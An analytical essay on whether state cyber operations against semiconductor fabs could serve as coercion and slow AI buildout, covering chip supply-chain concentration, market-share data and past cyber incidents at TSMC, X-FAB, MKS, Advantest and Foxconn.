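# Cyber disruption of chip fabrication as a means of coercion, and its possible effect on AI buildout

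## What the idea is and what it would have to achieve

Large AI systems run on specialised processors, and a small number of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced ones. These factories, called semiconductor fabrication plants or fabs, build circuits on discs of silicon. Computers control most of the machinery in a fab, so an intruder who reached those computers could in principle slow or stop production. The idea is that a state might use cyber operations, perhaps with help from AI systems, to reduce chip output, and use the reduction or the threat of one to put pressure on another government without starting a war. The pace of the AI buildout, meaning the growth of installed computing capacity for AI in chips, data centres and power, depends heavily on the same chips. A campaign against fabs might therefore slow AI development, either as a side effect or as its main aim.

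Versions of the idea have been in print since at least 2025, though the three papers discussed here mention it only briefly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Their account of sabotage mentions chip fabrication facilities once, as something that insiders might covertly tamper with, and otherwise concentrates on data centres, power plants and the training of models. Their example of an escalation ladder does not include fabs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists interference with chip manufacturing among the methods countries might use against each other's AI projects, as part of an open research question. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) expects adversaries to act against AI infrastructure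 through cyberspace, outer space and supply chains, but it also focuses mainly on data centres.

For the whole idea to work, three things have to be true together:

- **Output:** a cyber operation can cut a fab's production by a meaningful amount.
- **Leverage:** the cut serves a political purpose, in that some government does something, or refrains from something, because of it.
- **Delay:** the missing chips actually slow the AI buildout, and stockpiles, spare capacity or a shortage of electricity do not hide the loss.

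Each link can fail while the others hold. When a criminal gang halts a production line for a weekend, that is evidence that a cyberattack can cut output, but not that it can produce leverage. An earthquake can cause delay without giving anyone leverage. The probabilities also multiply, so someone who gives each link a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain about 22%. A state that only wants a rival to have fewer chips doesn't need leverage, but it is then engaged in sabotage rather than coercion.

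### How an AI chip is made

An annex to the OECD's *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines* divides chipmaking into four stages. Designers work out the circuit with specialised software. Wafer producers grow a cylinder of very pure silicon, slice it into thin discs (wafers) and polish them. The fab then builds the circuit on the wafer, layer by layer. Machines deposit a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, implant small amounts of other elements to set the electrical properties, strip the coating and repeat the process. In the last stage, machines cut the wafer into individual chips, called dies, which are then packaged and tested. Different companies often handle different stages. A "fabless" firm such as Nvidia designs chips but owns no fab, while a foundry such as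 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes other firms' designs in its own fabs.

Fabrication is slow because it is repetitive. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. According to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, manufacturing takes from 12 weeks on average to more than six months, depending on the complexity of the chip and its packaging.

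Cycle time is how long a wafer spends in the fab. Work in progress is the stock of partly processed wafers in the fab at a given moment. A fab with a steady flow and a three-month cycle time holds about three months of production. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. In the paper on its database of semiconductor production, the OECD measures capacity in wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers a fab can process in a month.

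Making an AI accelerator, the kind of processor that trains and runs AI models, takes more than one factory. Its main die is leading-edge logic, a processor chip made with the most advanced manufacturing generation in volume production. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked so that data can move quickly, sits beside it. Advanced packaging joins the two into one working device. In Marciniak's example of a typical Nvidia accelerator, TSMC may fabricate the main die, SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory, TSMC's packaging process joins the parts, a contract manufacturer such as Foxconn or Wistron builds the server, and a cloud company installs it.

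One missing input can halt production far downstream, even when every other part is ready. But accelerators also need network switches, optical parts, cooling and power equipment, and Marciniak notes that a shortage of any of these can delay usable capacity after the processors have arrived. If finished accelerators are already waiting in a warehouse for a grid connection, losing some of next month's wafers may not delay new capacity.

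Fabs run day and night, partly because a modern one costs tens of billions of dollars and idle machines earn nothing, and partly because stopping can damage unfinished wafers. In Business Today's *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop*, the consultant Pareekh Jain explains that a power failure or a halt in mid-process often ruins a wafer for good. A stoppage can therefore destroy weeks of earlier work as well as the hours of production lost. But some wafers may survive, and owners have a strong incentive to pay for backup systems and rehearse recovery, so a whole plant is not necessarily as fragile as its wafers.

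### Theft, extortion, sabotage and coercion

The word "cyberattack" covers several quite different acts, and most of what the news reports about chipmakers is not the one this idea needs.

Stealing a chipmaker's information does not interrupt its production. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that a former TSMC manager copied 21 confidential documents, some of them on technologies that Taiwan regards as critical, in an attempt to pass secrets to China, according to *Экс-менеджера TSMC обвинили в попытке передать Китаю секреты чипов*, a report by Darth Sahara (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. If the charges are true, TSMC may lose part of its technical lead over some years, but the theft did not reduce its chip output.

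Criminal extortion adds a demand for money. In November 2026 a hacker offered what he claimed were 46,000 TSMC employee records for three bitcoin, a little under $200,000. TechRadar's *TSMC confirms cyberattack and data breach* describes the offer as a sale, with a threat to leak the data if no buyer appeared. Cybernews' *Chip giant TSMC, hot target for identity theft, confirms data breach* describes it as a ransom demand. The files came from an outside cloud provider, and TSMC found no evidence of a breach in its own systems.

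Extortion can also stop production. Foxconn confirmed an attack on some of its North American factories in May 2026. Kalinga TV's *Foxconn confirms cyberattack on North American facilities; Operations now resuming gradually* named the Nitrogen ransomware group as the perpetrator and reported a temporary shutdown of several production lines at a Wisconsin site that makes AI servers. Such cases may be growing more common. Stanciuc (2026) draws that conclusion in *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production*, an article on Reuters' running tally of the year's incidents.

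A cyber disruption is a cyber operation that stops or degrades production, regardless of who carries it out or why. Engineers distinguish the office network from operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The distinction is useful, but an operation against either can be a disruption, because a factory may have to stop when it loses the office systems that hold its orders and schedules. The press reported the trouble at Foxconn's Wisconsin site as an IT incident, but the production lines still stopped.

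Covert sabotage damages production and hides the cause. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment and that SecurityWeek says the United States and Israel created. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than they expected, but that model of centrifuge broke often anyway, and about a year later they could say only that Stuxnet might be the reason. The analyst Ralph Langner thought the ambiguity was deliberate. In Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*, he argues that the attackers could have wrecked the plant but preferred to shorten the centrifuges' lives and leave the operators unable to understand their own control systems. He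 adds that the attackers seemed less concerned about discovery when they used a later variant.

Coercion means using harm, or the threat of harm, to make another party act or refrain from acting. It can work only if the victim knows that someone is causing the harm and what would make it stop. Criminal extortion works the same way, but it demands money from a company, which can decide by itself whether to pay.

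Secret sabotage of a chip fab can hold back a rival, but it can't convey a demand, and revealing it puts the sabotage at risk. Suppose a state secretly lowers the yield of a Taiwanese fab from 80% to 72% (the numbers are invented), so that a tenth of the good dies are lost. The engineers suspect contamination or a bad batch of chemicals and spend two months looking. During that time the fab's customers receive fewer accelerators, which is what the attacker wants if its aim is to hold back a rival. But no one in Taipei or Washington has any reason to change a policy, because as far as they know the fab has an ordinary production problem. Now suppose the attacker announces itself and states its terms. The governments learn whom to blame, though they may doubt the announcement, since anyone can claim responsibility for a drop in yield. The engineers learn that they are looking for an intruder,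 which probably shortens the search.

The MAIM proposal runs into this difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be "common knowledge", so that no one misreads an attack. But in the same part of the paper they praise cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic trouble. These aims are compatible if a rival believes the general capability exists without seeing a particular use of it. That belief may be enough to deter a state from a future project, but it is much harder to see how an unnoticed attack could end a dispute already under way. Attackers can choose to be seen, and Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, relayed the point that later attackers, unlike Stuxnet's, may want their victims to know.

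A coercer must also direct its demand at whoever can grant it. TSMC owns the fabs, the government in Taipei sets Taiwan's policy, and customers such as Nvidia, Apple and AMD depend on the chips. A demand about Taiwan's status or American arms sales would go to governments that do not run the damaged fabs, and it would work only if they cared enough about the damage to concede.

A state that wanted to coerce Taiwan might leave the fabs alone. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a hypothetical Chinese campaign that puts pressure on Taiwan through inspections and military exercises around the island, while Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that shipments to and from its fabs are safe.

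All of this would take place in what strategists call the grey zone, meaning hostile state activity below the level that other states would treat as armed conflict. The boundary depends partly on what the victims accept. Brookings (2026) argues that the United States and Taiwan have implicitly adopted Beijing's view that the grey zone covers anything short of physical force and therefore calls for restraint. On that view, a cyber operation that ruined wafers but hurt no one would probably fall within the grey zone, though a government that had just lost months of chip production might draw the line differently.

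### What the public evidence can show

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have disrupted a fab to extract a concession. The most recent related incident was another cyberattack on Foxconn, which assembles electronics and does not make leading-edge chips. Jones (2026), in *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim*, reported on 3 December that the company expected no material effect on its operations or finances. In July 2026, Taiwan disclosed AI-assisted attacks from overseas on government agencies, which the digital ministry said had dealt with them successfully (CNA, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). Planners have also considered other scenarios. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) examines two cases, a quarantine or blockade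 and the mass sabotage of undersea cables.

The absence of known cases is decent evidence that no one has tried this openly, but weak evidence about anything else. Covert sabotage can stay hidden for a very long time. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, describes a program, almost certainly made by a state, that silently falsified the results of engineering calculations. Its operators used it against Iran years before Stuxnet, and a public analysis appeared only in April 2026. Unexplained losses at a fab could have a similar cause, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Coercion is harder to hide because at least the victim must know of it, but a company and a government that received a private threat might both prefer to keep quiet.

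The remaining evidence is indirect and covers some of the three links better than others. Evidence on output comes partly from reports of cyber incidents, which show what intruders have stopped and for how long, though companies choose what to disclose and most of the intruders wanted money. Accidents, power cuts and strikes show how a fab loses production and recovers when no adversary is prolonging the damage or returning after the repair. Tests of AI systems measure how well they carry out cyber operations in environments built for testing, which differ from a working fab in their equipment and in the staff who monitor it.

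Claims about leverage have to rely on weaker evidence. The record of cyber coercion comes from other industries and other disputes. Analysts can work out who would gain from a stoppage and who would suffer, but that doesn't establish that any leader reasons that way. Exercises and surveys record what people with nothing at stake say they would do. Legal analysis can show a government which responses are open to it, but choosing among them is a political decision.

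Production data show how concentrated chip output is, which sets an upper limit on how much a stoppage could remove. Models can be used to estimate how many months of AI buildout would be lost, but they require assumptions about how much chip production stops and for how long. No public case of a deliberate attack supplies those two figures.

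## Where AI chips are made: the production data

A cyber operation can remove only the output of the plants it reaches, so its effect depends on how many firms and places make each part of an AI accelerator. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collects market shares for the whole supply chain, from AI models and cloud services down to refined minerals. Akimitsu labels the chip figures as 2025 market data, but the leading-edge logic figure traces to a 2021 report. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* reports newer shares of contract chipmaking from the market researcher TrendForce, and EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* gives newer estimates for memory.

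| Step | Leading share | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of AI accelerators | one firm, about 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Chip-design software | three firms, 74% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Blank silicon wafers | five firms, 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Leading-edge logic | Taiwan, 92% | 2021 report | Akimitsu |
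| Contract chipmaking of all kinds | TSMC, 72.5% | Q2 2026 | The Tribune |
| High-bandwidth memory (revenue) | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud infrastructure | three firms, 63% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

Nvidia's GB300, a recent accelerator, follows the usual production route. Nvidia designs the chip, TSMC fabricates and packages it, and it is then installed in a server in a data centre. TSMC prints the finest patterns on its wafers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. TSMC's packaging method is called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). The three memory suppliers are SK hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American.

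The 92% figure for leading-edge logic needs the most care, because it is an old measurement that predates TSMC's Arizona plant. *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, allows a rough check. TSMC's newest process, called 2-nanometre, is in volume production in the Taiwanese cities of Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. (These names are labels for manufacturing generations and no longer measure anything on the chip.) Its first 3-nanometre plants outside Taiwan open in 2027 and 2028. So all its 2- and 3-nanometre wafers, which brought in 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, still come from Taiwan. Samsung and Intel also make advanced logic outside Taiwan, so Taiwan's share is below 100% by an amount that depends on their volumes. A share near 90% remains plausible.

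Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports the company's share of all contract chipmaking, including chips for televisions. The figure doesn't measure Taiwan's share of AI chip production, because it isn't limited to AI chips and it covers a single company that also has fabs in China, Japan and the United States.

Memory has changed most, with SK hynix's share of HBM revenue falling from 58% in the first quarter of 2026 to 50% in the second, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026*, attributes the estimates to Counterpoint Research and notes that only Samsung gained share. By November, a Counterpoint director expected Samsung to take the lead in 2027, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元*.

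### The concentration index

To compare the steps, Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which American competition authorities use when they review mergers. It is the sum of the squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

A firm with 90% of a market adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 8,100 to the index. A single rival with the other 10% adds 100, while ten rivals with 1% each add 10 in total. Small firms therefore have little effect on the index, and Akimitsu leaves out those that a data source does not list separately, so the 8,100 for advanced packaging is a minimum. The market for EUV machines is a monopoly, so it scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, and for packaging that number is about 1.2.

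American agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Cloud infrastructure (1,410) and the use of frontier AI models (about 1,150) fall below that line, but most of the production steps they depend on are far above it. Akimitsu gives HBM a score of 4,174. With market shares from the second quarter of 2026, the score falls to about 3,900 (50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913), because Samsung's gain made the shares of HBM's only three suppliers more equal.

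### From market share to dependence

A high index does not by itself mean that buyers could not replace the leading firm's output if it stopped. Suppose one firm makes 90 of the 100 units the world buys each month, then stops production. For the same index, buyers would lose half their supply if its rivals could raise their output from 10 units to 50, but nine-tenths if the rivals were already at full capacity.

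The AI chip industry of 2026 appears to have little spare capacity. TrendForce reported that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were full. *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (吳, 2026) reported in October that demand for packaging exceeded TSMC's capacity, even though the company expands it every year. Shipments of DRAM (the ordinary memory chips that are stacked to make HBM) grew only about 4% in the third quarter, while revenue was almost five times that of a year earlier. Prices rise this sharply when demand exceeds supply. Counterpoint expects no major new memory fabs before 2028.

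TSMC can still shift some production when its factories are full. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production and moving capacity between generations. Smartphones brought in 21% of its revenue in the third quarter, against 68% for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators. If a fab shut down, TSMC could in principle cut phone chips first, where the processes match and the contracts allow it, so that Apple would lose supply before Nvidia did.

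Switching to another manufacturer takes time. Engineers lay out a chip for a particular company's process, so to move the GB300 to Samsung, Nvidia would have to adapt the layout, order new masks (the stencils that carry the pattern), run test wafers and wait for the yield to rise. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors that design work and lead times are long enough for TSMC to see its customers' plans several years ahead, which suggests that customers commit early. HBM may be easier to switch, judging by Samsung's gain in revenue share in a single quarter, though prices also affect those shares. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that natural disasters at suppliers hurt customers most when the missing part was specific and hard to replace.

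The number of separate sites also matters, but the index is calculated from firms' shares and doesn't reflect it. If a firm's 90% share came from five equal plants and each plant counted as a producer, its contribution to the index would fall from 8,100 to 1,620. A fire or an earthquake may stop only one plant, but an intruder might reach several at once if they share software, suppliers or a company network. The useful number for a cyber operation is therefore how many plants could keep running independently of one another, which market data do not include.

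ASML's monopoly shows how a high index can overstate the immediate danger. If ASML stopped shipping machines tomorrow, TSMC would still have the ones it has already installed. The stoppage would slow TSMC's expansion first and reduce its current output only later, as the installed machines needed parts and service.

### Production outside Taiwan

TSMC's first fab in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips commercially since the end of 2024. TSMC has completed a second and is installing its equipment, with 3-nanometre production due in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of the earlier plan. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first fab already contributes to profits, that a third should receive equipment in September 2027 and that site preparation for a fourth has begun. A 3-nanometre fab in Japan should follow in 2028.

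TSMC received a record $5.1 billion in subsidies from the United States, Japan, Germany and China in the first nine months of 2026, according to UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій*. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants* relayed a report that the company may build twelve fabs in Arizona, twice as many as it had committed to, but TSMC has not confirmed this.

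TSMC is still expanding in Taiwan while it adds production in Arizona. Wei said in October that over the next few years the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so about seven in ten of the new plants would be on the island.

Wafers made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported in July that the first American-made GB300 chips had to be flown there. As of April, TSMC did all of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, according to La Tercera's *Por qué los chips para IA fabricados en EE.UU. deben viajar*, which draws on reporting by CNBC. That was almost certainly still true in December, because the planned replacements in Arizona are due later. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to start production there in early 2028,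 and TSMC plans to have its own packaging plant running there by 2029, as 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* reported.

*Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amkor and TSMC have since signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging in Arizona. But accelerators may still have to be sent elsewhere for packaging. 聯合新聞網 understood that Amkor would mainly handle the simpler packaging that Apple uses, and would help with only the last stage of CoWoS.

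A stoppage at the packaging plants in Taiwan would therefore also delay accelerators that use chips made in Arizona. Until at least 2028, the Arizona fabs give Nvidia some protection against the loss of a fab in Taiwan but very little against the loss of packaging there.

Intel is the obvious alternative, since it already does advanced packaging in New Mexico and Oregon. La Tercera names Amazon and Cisco among the companies that use Intel's packaging services or are considering them. But a customer would have to adapt its product to Intel's methods. Wei said he believed that no other company was mass-producing packages as large as TSMC's biggest, which cover five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, makers of the largest accelerators have no other packaging supplier for now.

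TSMC's rivals have lost ground in contract chipmaking, the business of making chips for other firms. Samsung's share fell from 12.4% in early 2023 to 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌*. Much of that decline comes from TSMC's growth, since Samsung's quarterly sales are only about 15% below their 2024 peak. Intel is not among the six largest contract manufacturers, though the ranking excludes chips it makes for itself.

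### Fuel, gases and chemicals

Taiwan has almost no fuel of its own, and its fabs depend on foreign chemicals, components and machinery. In mid-March 2026, in the third week of the Iran war, Bloomberg Law's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* (2026) reported fears that the fighting would cut off chipmaking supplies and raise the cost of power in Taiwan. TSMC and government officials offered reassurance, while investors, analysts and industry executives warned that the risk was growing.

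The sales data show no loss of output. TSMC's revenue rose 12.1% from the first quarter to the second, on higher shipments as well as higher prices, and another 16.2% in the third. Its gross margin fell 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter, which the finance chief blamed mainly on the start of 2-nanometre production rather than on energy. Stocks and alternative suppliers may have covered a real gap, or the shortage may never have reached the fabs. We can't tell which from sales figures, so they are little help in estimating how long Taiwan could manage if deliveries stopped.

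Higher input prices alone rarely threaten chip production. As Akimitsu explains, they raise a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a gas makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost and its price triples, the chip costs about 0.2% more, but without the gas the chip cannot be made. Similarly, TSMC's margins let it absorb a larger power bill far more easily than a power shortage.

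China has already used its dominance of the gallium supply. It refines about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which is mostly a by-product of making aluminium. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Gallium goes mainly into radio, optical and power components rather than the processor die, so a shortage would affect AI data centres indirectly. But as a means of coercion, an export ban has an advantage over an intrusion into a fab, because everyone knows who imposed it and who can lift it.

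### Is concentration an asset?

Some AI governance researchers want the supply chain to stay concentrated. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) sets out a plan that would let governments halt or limit the training of dangerous AI systems. The plan requires governments to track new AI chips closely enough that only monitored data centres receive them. Barnett argues that this is feasible because a small number of fabs produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that it would become substantially harder if production spread. Barnett also expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

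Akimitsu sees the same concentration as a strategic vulnerability for the whole AI economy, because a blockade, an earthquake or a cyberattack could stop a plant that everyone depends on, and wants governments to build capacity elsewhere. Advocates of the "silicon shield" would add that the concentration gives other countries a reason to defend Taiwan.

I think these positions conflict less than they seem to, because inspectors need few producers while resilience needs many independent plants.

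TSMC's expansion into Arizona and Japan gives inspectors more sites to monitor, but they would still be dealing with the same company and its records. A new producer outside the monitoring agreement would be a bigger problem. The Chinese foundry SMIC's sales rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and its share of the contract market reached 5.4%, although that share covers chips of every kind.

Some of the conflict returns with cyber operations. Several plants under one owner are convenient to monitor partly because they share records and systems, but those shared systems might also let one intrusion stop several of them. A successful attack would give governments a strong reason to fund new producers in more countries, which over some years would reduce the concentration that Barnett's plan relies on.

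## Cyber incidents at chipmakers and suppliers

An accidental malware infection interrupted several TSMC fabs at once in August 2018. It is still the closest public precedent for a cyberattack on leading-edge chipmaking. The other known stoppages hit equipment suppliers, fabs that make older kinds of chips, and a factory that assembles AI servers.

### Stoppages inside fabs

TSMC was infected when its staff connected a new machine to the company network without first scanning it in isolation. The machine carried a variant of WannaCry, a self-spreading program that had infected computers worldwide in May 2017, and the malware spread through TSMC's private network to machines in other plants. After the company's press conference, Ted Chen reported in the Taipei Times that the 7-nanometre fabs, then the most advanced, took the longest to recover. C.C. Wei denied that it was a targeted attack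 or an insider's work. He said that nobody had demanded a ransom and that the malware had not encrypted any data.

The outbreak started on the evening of Friday 3 August. By Sunday afternoon TSMC had about 80% of the affected machines working again (TSMC, 2018), and its accounts give Monday 6 August as the date of full recovery. The company first expected the incident to reduce its third-quarter revenue by 3%, then lowered the estimate to 2%, or about $170 million. Most of that revenue would only arrive late, as TSMC was confident it could ship the delayed wafers in the fourth quarter. Its annual report also records a loss of NT$2,596 million, about $85 million, for costs it did not get back.

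Three days is about 3.3% of a quarter, so a 2% loss of quarterly revenue is roughly consistent with the malware idling 60% of TSMC's production for three days, although shipments lag behind production and TSMC said the degree of infection varied by fab. A bad batch of chemicals the following January cost TSMC more, about NT$3.4 billion.

The delay was tolerable partly because TSMC expected to catch up within months. A fab can catch up only if it has spare capacity, and in 2026 TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines are full. The same three-day stoppage today would probably leave customers short for longer.

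X-FAB, a contract manufacturer of chips for cars, industry and medical devices, had a much longer stoppage. Its processes are several generations older than those used for AI chips. After an attack on 5 July 2020, the company halted all its IT systems on the advice of security experts and, as a further precaution, chose to stop production at all six of its sites in Germany, France, Malaysia and the United States (X-FAB, 2020). Eight days later it had restarted one site and expected to restart the others within a week. It identified the malware as Maze, ransomware whose operators encrypt a victim's data, demand payment to unlock it and may also misuse the data they copy. X-FAB's IT systems were still down, so it could distribute this update only through a commercial news service, and it postponed its quarterly results by four weeks.

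After a detailed check, X-FAB expected no damage to its work in progress, even though its lines had stopped suddenly. This is evidence that an abrupt halt does not always ruin the wafers inside a fab. However, X-FAB makes older types of chips, and a controlled stop with the power still on is less harmful than a blackout.

The timing also helped, because orders had fallen by a third from the previous quarter during the pandemic and X-FAB had already planned to close its fabs for two weeks later in the summer to save money. It brought those closures forward. By late August every site was producing again, and X-FAB expected no loss of third-quarter revenue from the attack. It forecast revenue of $91–97 million, and the figures in X-FAB (2021) add up to about $96 million. But the company made that forecast seven weeks after the attack, so meeting it does not prove that the attack cost nothing.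 Revenue fell by 19% from the second quarter to the third and then rose by about 42% in the fourth. Some of that rise may have been deliveries that the attack delayed, and some was probably carmakers returning to the market, but the published figures do not separate the two.

Microchip Technology is an American company that makes controllers and other chips in its own fabs. In August 2024 it told investors that an intrusion had slowed production at some of its factories and affected its ability to fill orders. By early September it had restored most of its operations.

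### Suppliers and server factories

The largest reported loss began with a ransomware attack in February 2023 on MKS Instruments, which supplies vacuum, gas-control and optical parts for chipmaking machines. The attack interrupted production and shipments for weeks, and MKS estimated that it would reduce revenue that quarter by about $200 million. Applied Materials, one of the biggest makers of chipmaking machines, then told investors that a cyber incident at a supplier would reduce its sales by about $250 million, or around 4%, in the following quarter. It did not name the supplier, but analysts and the press identified it as MKS.

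Applied was only one of MKS's customers, but its expected loss was larger than MKS's. A machine worth millions of dollars cannot ship without a part worth far less, so losses can grow as they move down the supply chain. The effect on chip production, however, was slow. As with a halt at ASML, the attack delayed new machines and so threatened future capacity more than current output.

Advantest, a Japanese company whose machines test finished chips, was less disrupted. It detected ransomware on 15 February 2026, isolated the affected systems and took others offline as a precaution. In its first notice, the company did not yet know whether the intruders had taken any data (Advantest, 2026). On 4 March, production, shipping and customer support were running, and Advantest expected no material effect on that year's results (*IT System Incident Update*, 2026). In July, Chiang (2026) reported in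 *Advantest lifts fiscal 2026 forecast as AI chip test demand surges* that Advantest had raised its forecast of operating profit growth for the next year from 26% to 70%. The boom in AI chips hid any slowdown the attack may have caused.

The May 2026 attack on Foxconn's AI-server campus in Wisconsin was the incident closest to the AI buildout. Most of what is known about how long production stopped comes from workers who spoke to a local television station, TMJ4, for *Network outage halts production, impacting workers at Foxconn’s Mount Pleasant campus* (2026). By their account, the night shift stopped work at about 3:30 a.m. on Friday 1 May, and Foxconn closed production for that day and the next. On Monday it turned workers away in the car park and told them not to come in on Tuesday, and production was still down on Wednesday. One assembly operator said the shutdown covered every shift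 and every building.

On 7 May Foxconn described the problem as a "technical issue" and called plant operations stable. Five days later it confirmed a cyberattack and said the factories were returning to normal production. But in TMJ4's *Foxconn confirms cyberattack as workers report slow recovery*, an employee said some internal systems were still down and doubted that much was running, although people had returned to the production floor. The campus therefore lost at least six days of production and probably ran slowly for several more.

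Nobody has published the number of servers that the stoppage delayed. It can't be inferred from the sales of the parent company, Foxconn (officially Hon Hai), which were its highest ever for the month of May (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Hon Hai reports highest May sales on strong AI demand*). The Wisconsin campus had about 1,500 jobs in late 2025 (Chung, 2026, *Foxconn confirms cyberattack on North American facilities*), so it could lose a week's work without noticeably affecting the sales of a company that size.

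The attack that Foxconn confirmed in early December was a new incident, claimed on 29 November by a different group, WhiteArmor, which demanded $15 million. Jones reported that the group had appeared only in October and that Foxconn had found no encryption on its systems. However, Infobae's *Foxconn, que fabrica productos de Apple, confirmó un ciberataque* (2026) reports that Foxconn acknowledged a breach of its servers. Estimates of the amount of data stolen range from 12 to 55 gigabytes, and nobody has independently verified the contents. WhiteArmor has not said when it took the files, so the intrusion could be older than the announcement.

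### Theft without lost output

The best-documented state operations against chip firms are espionage. In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported that hackers it linked to China had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies and taken chip designs and source code. The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that the same group had been inside the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 until early 2020. Proofpoint, an American security company, found that three more groups, which it considered Chinese and state-backed, had tried to deceive employees of Taiwanese chip firms and their suppliers between March and June 2025.

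None of these operations is known to have stopped a production line. They do show that state hackers can remain inside a chipmaker's network for two years, longer than criminal gangs usually stay. But a network that holds chip designs may be well separated from the machines that process wafers, and public accounts do not establish that the hackers could have interfered with production.

Stolen employee records could also help spies recruit people. In November 2026, Cybernews reported a leak of TSMC employee records. The sample the hacker posted included home addresses, bank account numbers and emergency contacts for 499 employees. Fraudsters are the most likely buyers, but a foreign intelligence service might also want such a list. Cybernews also noted that Taiwanese investigators had accused SMIC in 2025 of secretly hiring engineers on the island.

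TSMC also reported the leak of employee data to America's financial regulator, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC, dati dei dipendenti online* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMC confirms employee data leak, hackers claim access to 46,000 records* noted that the company has not confirmed the hacker's figure of 46,000 records. In June 2023, the LockBit ransomware gang demanded $70 million over data stolen from Kinmax, one of TSMC's IT suppliers. TSMC's production continued in both cases.

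### How the cases compare

The table sets the better-documented cases side by side. "Not material" is the company's own description.

| Case | Cause | Production affected | Interruption | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, August 2018 | Accidental malware infection | Several fabs in Taiwan | About 3 days | $85 million loss; about $170 million of revenue at risk of delay |
| X-FAB, July 2020 | Ransomware | All six sites | 8 days at the first to restart, up to about 2 weeks elsewhere | Not material |
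| MKS, February 2023 | Ransomware | Factories for equipment parts | Weeks | About $200 million in revenue, and about $250 million at Applied Materials |
| Advantest, February 2026 | Ransomware | None reported | None reported | Not material |
| Foxconn, May 2026 | Attack claimed by a ransomware group | Wisconsin campus, including AI servers | At least 6 days, then slow running | No figure published |
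| TSMC, November 2026 | Data theft from a cloud provider | None | None | No figure published |
| Foxconn, December 2026 | Data theft and extortion | None reported | None reported | Not material |

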